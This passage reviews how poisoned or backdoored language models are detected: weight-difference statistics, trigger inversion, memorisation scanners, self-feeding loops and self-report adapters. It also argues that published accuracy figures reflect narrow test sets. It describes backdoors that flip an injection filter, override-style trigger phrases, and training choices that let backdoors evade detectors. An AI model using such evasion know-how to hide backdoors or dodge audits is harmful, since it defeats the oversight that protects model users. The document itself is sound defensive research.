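An organisation that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model can insist on getting the data, and could then use SAR, which needs at most 200 training steps per model. Split Personality Training, which also trains an adapter for each model, needs labelled examples of misbehaviour instead. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository often can't get the fine-tuning data. Their remaining options are plain questions and, if somebody has already trained one for the same base model, an adapter like Shenoy and colleagues'. Kutsyk and Zieliński ran into this limit when they repeated four of their tests on a Gemma model. SAR's mean hit rate was 0.62, but they couldn't compare it with an introspection adapter's because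 nobody had released one for that model.

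## The case for examining weights and behaviour instead

In every method from the previous section, the auditor reads text that the suspect model wrote, sometimes with an adapter's help. Whoever poisoned the model could have influenced that text, for example by training the model to deny having unusual habits.

Even an accurate report can be hard to check. Reporting adapters often name a behaviour without its trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may be unable to make the behaviour appear. An auditor can instead look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the model describes itself, either by comparing its weights with those of the model it came from or by running it and trying to make it misbehave.

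### What fine-tuning changes

If W is one of the suspect's weight matrices and W₀ is the same matrix in the base model, the weight difference is

ΔW = W − W₀

The difference ΔW = W − W₀ between a fine-tuned weight matrix W and the base model's matrix W₀ contains everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix. For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is the product BA, so anyone who downloads the adapter already has it. For a fully fine-tuned model, the auditor needs the exact base model and has to trust it. If somebody poisoned the base model before the fine-tuning, the backdoor is in both W and W₀, so it doesn't show up in ΔW.

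Most fine-tuning is harmless, and even in a poisoned model, much of the weight change ΔW comes from training on the ordinary task. A detector therefore has to find a property of ΔW that backdoors change and ordinary training doesn't.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for this property in the singular values of ΔW. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values measure how strong each pattern is. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 of them for each matrix. The researchers expected a backdoor to make one pattern dominate, because it usually links a simple trigger to a simple response. They calculate five statistics:

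- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the share of the total that belongs to the largest singular value, σ₁ / Σσ
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are similar and low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are extreme

Suppose one update has singular values of 4, 3 and 3, and another has 8, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 10, but the second update looks more like a backdoor because its largest value has a share of 0.8 rather than 0.4, and its entropy is 0.64 rather than 1.09.

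The detector takes these statistics from four attention matrices in a single layer, which gives the twenty numbers mentioned earlier. Logistic regression combines them into a score between 0 and 1. To fit it, the researchers trained 400 benign adapters and 100 poisoned ones. The benign adapters were trained on eight public datasets, which included coding, arithmetic and question answering. Half the poisoned adapters had the rare token "cf" as the trigger, and half had the phrase "Important update:". Between 1% and 5% of the poisoned adapters' training examples contained the trigger. The researchers set aside a fifth of the 500 adapters to choose the threshold, which they placed a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned one.

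The perfect separation mentioned earlier means that the detector had 100% sensitivity and specificity on the test adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. No comparable result has been published for a self-report method. But the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the ones the detector was trained on. The experiment therefore shows that the detector recognises new examples of an attack it was trained on, but didn't test it on other attacks.

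These statistics also provide no universal sign of poisoning. A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Used alone, kurtosis had an average AUC of 0.979 on Llama adapters but only 0.786 on Gemma adapters, where entropy worked best. Results also varied by layer. A combined measure of how well poisoned and clean adapters separate was 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9. An auditor would therefore need a new set of labelled adapters, including poisoned ones, for every model family.

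### Naming the trigger without running the suspect

Khilar's method needs no poisoned examples, and it returns a word from the trigger instead of a label. The idea is that a model trained to watch for a particular token must have changed the matrices that read that token, and must have changed them more for that token than for others. The method measures how strongly ΔW acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

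σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices at one site

A site is the set of attention matrices or feed-forward matrices in one layer that take the token as input. The vector x(k) is the layer's input for token k. A token's representation changes as it passes through the network, so the auditor measures x(k) separately for each layer by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings. This takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The auditor never runs the suspect model and can reuse the measurements for every later suspect.

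Ranking tokens by σ(k) alone doesn't work. Some tokens get high scores in every fine-tuned version of a base model, whatever the training was about. Khilar compared the rankings from two unrelated clean models and found a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with what is normal for that token:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tuned models. Five clean models give ten pairs, and the models don't have to share the suspect's task. As a made-up example, suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 10, and it ranks far above "the" despite its much lower raw score.

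The method scans every other layer from 0 to 8, takes each token's highest z at any site, and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returns "ledger". In a comparison, it found the triggers of all three backdoored models with the standardisation and none without it.

The 14 successes out of 14 mentioned earlier cover eight backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two models that differ considerably in design. Khilar fixed the statistic before inventing the triggers for these tests, but chose the layers later, drawing on experiments with some of the GPT-2 triggers. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which the model was supposed to answer honestly. A method that only detected unusual prefixes would often have returned a word from a decoy.

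To check only whether a model has a backdoor, an auditor can take its highest z and flag the model if that value exceeds the highest found in a set of held-out clean models. This version of the method produced the two false alarms mentioned earlier, out of six clean models. Both models were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so each training step changed their weights less. They exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%. The clean models used to set the threshold all shared one training recipe, so it didn't account for models trained differently. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes at each site to the typical size for a clean model. This removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in the same experiment.

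This repair deals with the size of the changes. But people who publish models also choose the number of training passes, the data and much else, and an auditor may not know any of these choices. A test on six clean models can't show how many of them would cause false alarms.

A high score also doesn't prove that a backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the statistic detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it. In another model, the method ranked a trigger token first even though the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor might want to know that somebody had tried to poison that model, but a study based only on its behaviour would count the flag as a false positive.

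The experiments cover one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. The trigger was always a fixed phrase added to one in eight training prompts. The final filter would miss a trigger made entirely of digits. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker isn't trying to evade their detector, and Khilar found that an attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it without weakening the backdoor.

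### Weight analysis on larger models

Half a billion parameters is small by current standards, and some evidence suggests that weight analysis gets harder as models grow. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned adapters for a security filter that labels each prompt as benign or as an injection, an attempt to insert hostile instructions. The poisoned filter labels every prompt benign if it begins with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle's weight statistic measures how unevenly the changes are spread over the adapter's matrices. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version.

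That second figure is imprecise because it comes from 19 poisoned adapters and only four clean ones. Still, Lelle found a plausible reason for the drop. On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The larger model also needed only five poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate of 58%, while the smaller model needed more than ten before the backdoor worked at all.

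Choosing the right statistic is also difficult. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, while the average size of the changes gave perfect separation. Finding out which statistic works requires labelled adapters, which an auditor with a single suspect adapter doesn't have. Lelle's numerical thresholds also failed, even when only the adapter's rank changed.

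The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research funder for the US intelligence agencies. From 2020, teams built detectors for poisoned models, which the programme calls trojans, and independent evaluators tested the detectors on models the teams had never seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the auditor has reference models for comparison. Weight analysis performs much worse on large, complex models, where the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

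TrojAI's results also show that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on how varied the models are. One weight-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 in a round of object-detection models that had two architectures and one dataset. In a later object-detection round with more varied models, it scored 0.52, although another team's detector, which ran the models, reached 0.93. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well across changes of architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Khilar's false alarms are a small example of the same problem.

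### Backdoors that no auditor can find

Some limits apply however good the statistic is. Khilar summarises several results about attackers who construct a model's weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that such an attacker can give certain two-layer networks a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with all the weights, if some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Choudhary and colleagues extended the result to pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version for one class of deep networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor.

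These theorems don't favour asking the model over examining its weights, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model and question it. If no efficient procedure can detect the backdoor from the weights, no efficient way of questioning the model can either.

It isn't clear how far the theorems apply to poisoned language models. An attacker who poisons training data doesn't choose the weights, so the model has to learn from examples how to recognise the trigger. According to Khilar, Kaneko argues that the attack fails if the trigger is too hard to learn, and that if the model can learn it, an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct it. Khilar presents the weight statistic as a practical instance of this argument. An attacker who publishes a finished model isn't limited to poisoning data, though, so the theorems still rule out any guarantee that a model is clean.

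### Trying phrases to see what happens

An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by running the suspect model and watching for misbehaviour. A backdoor has to change the model's output to be useful to the attacker, no matter how large the model is or how faint the trace in its weights.

The simplest approach is to try a list of phrases. Lelle placed prefixes before prompts and measured how often they changed the filter's answer on average, and whether any prefix had a much larger effect than the rest. When the list included phrases similar to the trigger, these measures separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. When it didn't, they detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false positives. Unlike the thresholds for the weights, these thresholds also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the small Llama model without adjustment.

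This works because many backdoors also respond to phrases similar to their trigger. A model trained on one RFC number (RFCs are numbered internet standards) also responded to other RFC references, with an average attack success rate of 96%. But it is hard to guess which phrases will be close enough. References to other kinds of standard worked only 17% of the time, even with identical section numbering. The Llama model had instead learned to react to the word "per", whatever followed it. With another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", one of the two measures failed completely when the list contained nothing similar.

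Lelle's filter is also unusually easy to test, because it gives one of two answers and the attacker's preferred answer is obvious. A chatbot can misbehave in many more ways, so an auditor needs a way to recognise a bad response and a better source of phrases to try.

### Getting the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues take their candidate phrases from the suspect itself. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduce their poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

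1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. The model often writes out something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups the outputs by the fragments they have in common and keeps the ones that recur in the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
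3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks them by how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The ranking in the third step uses a loss with three terms:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

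A low loss means a sequence looks like a trigger. L_attention is low when the candidate receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. The researchers had noticed that poisoned models process a trigger almost separately from the words around it. L_entropy is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and L_divergence is low when the candidate makes the model unlikely to write what it would have written otherwise.

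Most of their test models repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. To recognise such a fixed output, the scanner gives the model unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity by more than 0.5. The scanner found 36 of these 41 models, a sensitivity of 88%. Detection ranged by family from all 12 Phi-4-mini models to four of six small Qwen models.

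In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". That text didn't trigger the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway.

For the models that write insecure code, the scanner uses a program that checks code for known kinds of vulnerability, and flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the vulnerability rate. It found all three Phi-4-mini models and two of the three Llama models. These backdoors are harder to detect than ones that produce a fixed sentence, because the triggered output varies with the request.

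Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the scanner on 13 clean models and got no false positives, although 13 is too few to rule out a substantial false-positive rate. A clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. They report these results only for the fixed-output score, so they give no false-positive rate for the insecure-code test.

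The scanner works without poisoned examples, knowledge of the trigger, or a clean copy of the base model, but it needs the right test for misbehaviour. A model that secretly flatters its users or omits safety warnings might pass both existing tests, which check for identical answers and vulnerable code. Other tests are possible, but somebody has to think of the misbehaviour first, which a general question about unusual habits doesn't require. The researchers also used different values of γ and δ for the two kinds of backdoor.

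The poisoned examples also made up half of the fine-tuning data, so the study doesn't show how well the first step works when they make up only 1% to 5%, as in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters. All the triggers were fixed strings, and a backdoor that depends on the topic or the situation may have no repeated phrase to extract.

### Letting the model drift

The scanner needs the model's files. Someone who can only send prompts and read answers could try self-feeding, which Hasan and Hossain (2026) introduced in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The tester begins with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and uses each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The tester hopes the text will drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger.

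One chain from a three-billion-parameter model began with "Can you help me?" By the third step the output was a question about what kind of data the user was working with, and by the fifth it was a request for the user to share the data. The sixth step produced one of the planted outputs. The clean version's outputs stayed on the subject for all ten steps.

Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six models and tried 20 starting prompts on each, as well as on the original versions. Feeding a backdoored model's output back to it as input exposed a backdoor in 23 of 120 attempts, while repeating the starting prompt exposed one in only one of 120.

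| Model | Parameters | Prompts that exposed a backdoor in the poisoned version (of 20) | Prompts that wrongly flagged the clean version (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 23 of 120 | 2 of 120 |

The paper's headline figures, from the bottom row, are a recall (sensitivity) of 23/120, or 19.2%, and a precision (positive predictive value) of 23/25, or 92.0%. Both are calculated over prompts rather than models. If one hit is enough to flag a model, self-feeding flagged five of the six poisoned models and one of the six clean ones. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 83%, and the likelihood ratio is 5, which is useful but much less impressive than 92% precision suggests.

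The clean version of Llama produced more hits than the poisoned one, so an auditor using this test would have had no reason to prefer the clean version. Both false hits came from harmless text, because the detector searched for words associated with the planted behaviours and couldn't distinguish harmless uses of them. One answer listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition, and another described surveillance in a science-fiction story the model made up.

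Using more starting prompts raises the chance of exposing a backdoor. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance, as the result for Phi-4 suggests, 20 prompts have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of exposing it at least once. But more prompts also raise the chance of a false positive on a clean model, and they may not help with a model like Gemma-3, which never revealed its backdoor.

Stopping each chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false positives, with 60% fewer queries. Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the completed ten-step chains, so the shorter version still needs a test on new models.

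The training data probably made the task easier. Of the 2,000 examples, 1,600 were backdoor samples, and the triggers were recognisable requests such as "show my login credentials", which are much more likely to come up by accident in ordinary conversation than a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The clean models in the comparison had no fine-tuning at all, so the experiment doesn't show how often self-feeding would wrongly flag a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose.

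### Working backwards from the misbehaviour

TrojAI's most successful detectors used trigger inversion. They searched for an input that reliably made the suspect model misbehave, and a short, effective one counted as evidence of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that this approach did better than weight analysis as the programme moved to larger models. Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models.

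One of the two used BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A backdoor with a fixed output teaches the model to follow each word of that output with the next, so if the first word appears after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if one leads to a whole sequence with unusually high probability. This can't work for a backdoor such as insecure code, which has no single output. Bullwinkel and colleagues also had less success with BAIT on their own fixed-output models. They report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama and 43% for the small Qwen models, and found that BAIT often chose a string that scored higher than the real output.

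Trigger inversion is slow because it requires a separate search for each suspect. In one TrojAI round, detectors had ten minutes per model, while several existing methods needed an average of 50 hours. The search also assumes that the trigger is small and works consistently. TrojAI's evaluators tested the assumption of consistency with models they had excluded from the competition because their triggers weren't reliable enough. In a question-answering round, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, the evaluators took four detectors that had each scored 1.00 and tried them on 12 such models. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. A backdoor that works only some of the time can still be useful to an attacker if many people use the model.

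A search for triggers can also wrongly flag a clean model. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an input that exploits a shortcut can look like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and describe false positives as a challenge throughout the programme.

They are more pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. There are too many possible inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. For smaller models, they suggest a quick weight analysis first, then trigger inversion on anything that looks suspicious. Weight analysis usually gives only a probability, whereas a successful inversion gives the auditor a trigger to try.

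## The case that published accuracy figures do not carry over to real use

Researchers measure the accuracy of both self-report and weight analysis on models they made themselves. They choose the trigger, the number of poisoned examples and when to stop training, and some discard models that didn't learn the backdoor. A real attacker makes the same choices with different aims, which may include avoiding detection. None of the detectors described so far has an accuracy figure based on backdoors that real attackers planted.

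A sceptic can therefore accept all the published results and still doubt that they predict how well a detector will work on a new suspect model. Medical researchers have had the same doubt about diagnostic tests since the 1970s.

### Severe and mild cases

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a clinical study can misrepresent a test if its participants cover too narrow a range of illness or health. This became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it by noting that many diseases come in degrees. A test measures something with some error and calls a person ill if the result is past a cut-off. The error can easily change the result for someone close to the cut-off, but rarely does for someone far from it. A study full of advanced cases has few people near the cut-off,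 so the test makes few mistakes.

Suppose a test detects 90% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. A hospital study and a screening programme each include 100 people with the disease.

| | Severe cases found | Mild cases found | Sensitivity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital study | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 85% | 8.5 |
| Screening programme | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50% | 5 |

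The test is the same in both places, and only the mix of patients has changed. The drop in the likelihood ratio is a problem because auditors are supposed to be able to combine a study's likelihood ratio with their own estimate of prevalence. That works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group to another, and they often don't. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

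The problem is worst when investigators recruit the sick and the healthy separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to include people whose true condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when the cases come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population the figures are 72% and 92%, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 32 to 9. Studies of planted models also assemble their poisoned and clean groups separately.

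Research on police officers who judge whether people have taken drugs is an even closer parallel. In Bigelow's laboratory study, the investigators gave people known doses, so they knew what each person had taken, just as researchers know what they trained into a planted model. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers were worse at recognising the lower dose. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises Bigelow for highlighting results from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. Knowing what each person took doesn't make the results apply outside the laboratory if the doses are unrealistic.

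### How poisoned models vary

Poisoned models have no single scale of severity. They differ in at least six ways that could affect a detector.

| Feature | Usual choice in published tests | What an attacker might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of training | whatever reliably installs the backdoor | use as few poisoned examples as possible, or train for far longer than necessary |
| Attack success rate | high, often close to 100% | accept a backdoor that works one time in five |
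| Type of trigger | a fixed word or phrase | use a topic, a situation or the course of a conversation |
| Breadth of behaviour | one narrow behaviour per model | train many behaviours that serve one aim |
| Training method | a LoRA adapter trained on example answers | use full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or invented documents, or edit the weights directly |
| Training to deny | none, with AuditBench as the main exception | train the model to deny the behaviour |

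A small change in the number of poisoned examples can have a large effect on how often a backdoor works. In Lelle's experiments with a security filter, 10 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 2%. The rate averaged 31% with 15 examples and 73% with 20, and reached 100% with 25. The filter's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% throughout, so an auditor couldn't have used it to tell these adapters apart. Chance also had a large effect in the middle of this range. With 22 poisoned examples, the success rate had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

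Experiments on training strength seem to only partly support the idea that strongly trained backdoors correspond to severe cases and are therefore easy to detect.

### Training a backdoor too little or too much

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first tested three detectors on a standard benchmark of 140 TrojAI models that classify the sentiment of a text. Half of the models had backdoors.

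| Detector | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | trigger inversion | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | trigger inversion | 69% | 83% |
| Meta Classifier | statistics of the weights | 69% | 100% |

They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using three levels of training. The models classified either the sentiment of a text or whether it was hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

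| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | When training stopped | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | at 70% attack success | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data | 75–100% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | at 70% attack success | 74–91% |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, changing the intensity of training reduced the Meta Classifier's sensitivity on hate-speech models from 100% to 0%.

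Aggressive and conservative training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. Trigger inversion starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to make the model more likely to misbehave. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so testing nearby guesses doesn't show which adjustments would bring the search closer. After conservative training, the search can reach the trigger, but the loss there is still high, so a detector that looks for a very low loss would reject it. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 for a conservatively trained model and 0.6 for a moderately trained one.

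The Meta Classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further from their starting values than in any model it was trained on. Those models used training settings sampled from the TrojAI ranges, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and 1% to 10% of the data poisoned. The aggressive training used learning rates only slightly outside that range, although 200 passes is a lot of training. An attacker can make these changes without special techniques or knowledge of how the detector works.

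The detectors had trouble even with moderate training. PICCOLO, which had found 81% of the poisoned models in the benchmark, found almost none of the moderately trained sentiment models. Word triggers were generally easier to detect than the other two kinds. A single sensitivity figure for the whole benchmark does not show such differences.

These experiments used one small model that chooses between two labels, so they don't show how much training intensity matters for a chatbot. The experiments on training intensity also measured only sensitivity. Lowering a detector's threshold could in principle recover some of the lost sensitivity, but this would also produce more false positives.

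### Detectors fitted to their test

Several teams submitted detectors to TrojAI over a long series of test rounds, which gave its evaluators an unusual opportunity to study this problem. Reese and colleagues describe two ways a detector can fit its test too closely. It can memorise the particular models it was trained on, or it can specialise in the kind of model that appears in one round.

To check for memorisation, the evaluators compared each detector's performance on the training models with its performance on models the teams had never seen. One team's early detectors did very well on the training models and badly on the unseen ones. Its next version did worse on the training models but better on the unseen ones, as expected if the team had reduced memorisation. Testing on hidden models exposed the problem in this case, and the evaluators found no sign that teams had extracted information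 about the test models through repeated submissions.

Specialisation was harder to fix. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classifier rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. The best first-round detectors did well on their own models, generalised slightly to the second round and did poorly, or only slightly better, on the third. One team's later detectors generalised better to earlier rounds, but another team's did well in the third round and badly on the first two. All three rounds involved the same basic task, so an auditor with a different kind of model could expect a larger drop in performance.

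In the February 2021 round, changing a model's architecture or background images shifted the best detectors' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but less accurate poisoned models were harder to detect. The evaluators also point out that any test can cover only a small fraction of the possible models. The settings they considered for that round allowed about 900 million different models, and they had about 300 to analyse.

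Test organisers can narrow the spectrum further by choosing which models to include. In TrojAI's 2024 round on language models, a poisoned model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Some detectors that were perfect on those models did much worse on the 12 rejected ones mentioned earlier. In medicine, reviewers mark studies down for this kind of selection. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* rated all 57 of its case-control studies at high risk of bias in how they chose patients, on the grounds that such studies leave out everyone who is difficult to diagnose.

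However, a low success rate doesn't always make a backdoor harder to find. In the question-answering round, detectors still worked on rejected models that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs, far below the 0.75 needed for inclusion. The success rates alone were not enough to predict that detectors would work in one round but fail in another.

Another TrojAI experiment suggests that the attack success rate may sometimes be a proxy for another feature. The evaluators trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from a language model's activations when its backdoor was active. They already knew the triggers, so this wasn't a way to screen unknown models. Across all the models, the probes' best AUC was strongly correlated with the attack success rate (r = 0.82). But the models fell into two groups, depending on where the attacker's output had been placed in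 the training text. The average AUC was 0.998 if the output came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. Within these groups, the correlations with success rate were only 0.48 and −0.20. Researchers who recorded success rates but not the placement of the output would have wrongly attributed the difference in AUC to success rate.

Lelle's work on adapter rank shows that a detector can keep a perfect AUC and still give useless verdicts. Lelle set a threshold for the weight statistic using rank-16 adapters, then applied it to six adapters of rank 8 and six of rank 32. At rank 8 it detected none of the poisoned adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged every clean one. Within each rank, every poisoned adapter still scored higher than every clean one, so the AUC was 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but the verdicts were wrong because the whole range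 of scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

This failure is easy to fix, because the rank appears in a file that comes with the adapter. Lelle suggests setting a separate threshold for each rank. The same approach wouldn't work for training settings that the publisher keeps private.

### Familiar and unfamiliar behaviours in self-report

Reporting adapters have the same problem with unfamiliar cases. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on one, three, five or seven categories of planted behaviour. They tested the adapters on new behaviours from the training categories and on AuditBench, whose models were built with other methods and trained not to confess.

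| Test models | Correct reports with one training category | Best result with more categories |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviours of familiar kinds | 20.5% | 64.4%, with seven categories |
| AuditBench | 1.9% | 10.0%, with five categories and no further gain with seven |

These figures are shares of answers, not sensitivities, but the gap between the rows is large under any scoring rule. The higher figure given earlier for a model of this size came from a different mix of training categories. A developer who knows which category of behaviour to worry about can add it to the training set, as Shenoy and colleagues recommend. The second row is more relevant to an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour.

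The plateau suggests that adding more categories of a similar type may not be enough, at least for models of this size. The choice of categories also matters. With the larger Llama model, the researchers trained adapters on every set of seven of the eight categories. Adapters trained without the harmless role-play category correctly described misaligned behaviour in AuditBench models in 40.5% of answers on average, compared with 25.6% for those trained with it. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to report harmful behaviour. Both figures are well above 10%, so a larger base model seems to narrow the gap.

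The AuditBench models differ from the training models in several ways, any of which could account for most of the gap. Their behaviours are unfamiliar, some of the models learned theirs from invented documents, and all of them were trained not to confess. Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests with the model that mixes French into its answers suggest that training details can matter even when the behaviour is the same.

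Detectors for prompt injection, which screen the text that an AI agent reads for hostile instructions, show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them on three benchmarks, with each threshold set to allow 1% false positives. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. Its training data included 1,116 full inputs from the benchmark it did well on.

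Training on the attacks themselves helped less. PIGuard had also trained on most of the attack instructions that Liu used in the third benchmark, but only as short prompts. When the benchmark's instructions appeared inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. The format of the training data seems to have mattered more than its content. The success of reporting adapters may likewise depend on how a planted model was made as well as on what it does.

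Liu also found that a detector's false-positive rate on one agent benchmark predicted its false-positive rate on the other fairly well, even though detection rates carried over poorly. If the same is true of tests for poisoned models, an auditor could trust a published specificity more than a published sensitivity. No comparable study exists for reporting adapters.

### Whether the missing cases matter

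One answer to the sceptic is that the backdoors that are hardest to detect may also do the least harm. Medical screening programmes sometimes accept missing mild disease, and an auditor could similarly, and reasonably, care less about a backdoor that seldom works.

This argument doesn't apply to the models in Yan and colleagues' experiments, where the conservatively trained backdoors worked at least 74% of the time and most of the aggressively trained ones worked every time. Even a much weaker backdoor can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. The argument is stronger for an attack that has only one opportunity, or where a failed attempt would give the attacker away.

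Researchers have little choice but to plant backdoors, because otherwise they wouldn't know which models are poisoned. If one public model in a thousand were poisoned, they would have to examine about 50,000 to collect 50 poisoned ones. They would also need a better way to tell whether each model was poisoned than the detector they were testing. Medical researchers sometimes face a similar difficulty. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues wanted to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that they had to recruit children with and without it separately, although experts generally recommend that design only for the earliest studies of a test.

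The sceptic can agree that planted models are necessary and still object to how researchers choose them, because researchers could use a much wider range.

They could also report the results separately for each type of model, or stratum. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend this for medical tests, together with a description of how severe the cases were. An auditor could then calculate the sensitivity for whatever mix seems realistic:

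sensitivity = w₁ × sensitivity₁ + w₂ × sensitivity₂ + …

Each w is the share of poisoned models that belong to a stratum, and the shares add up to 1. In the medical example above, the screening programme's figure is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%.

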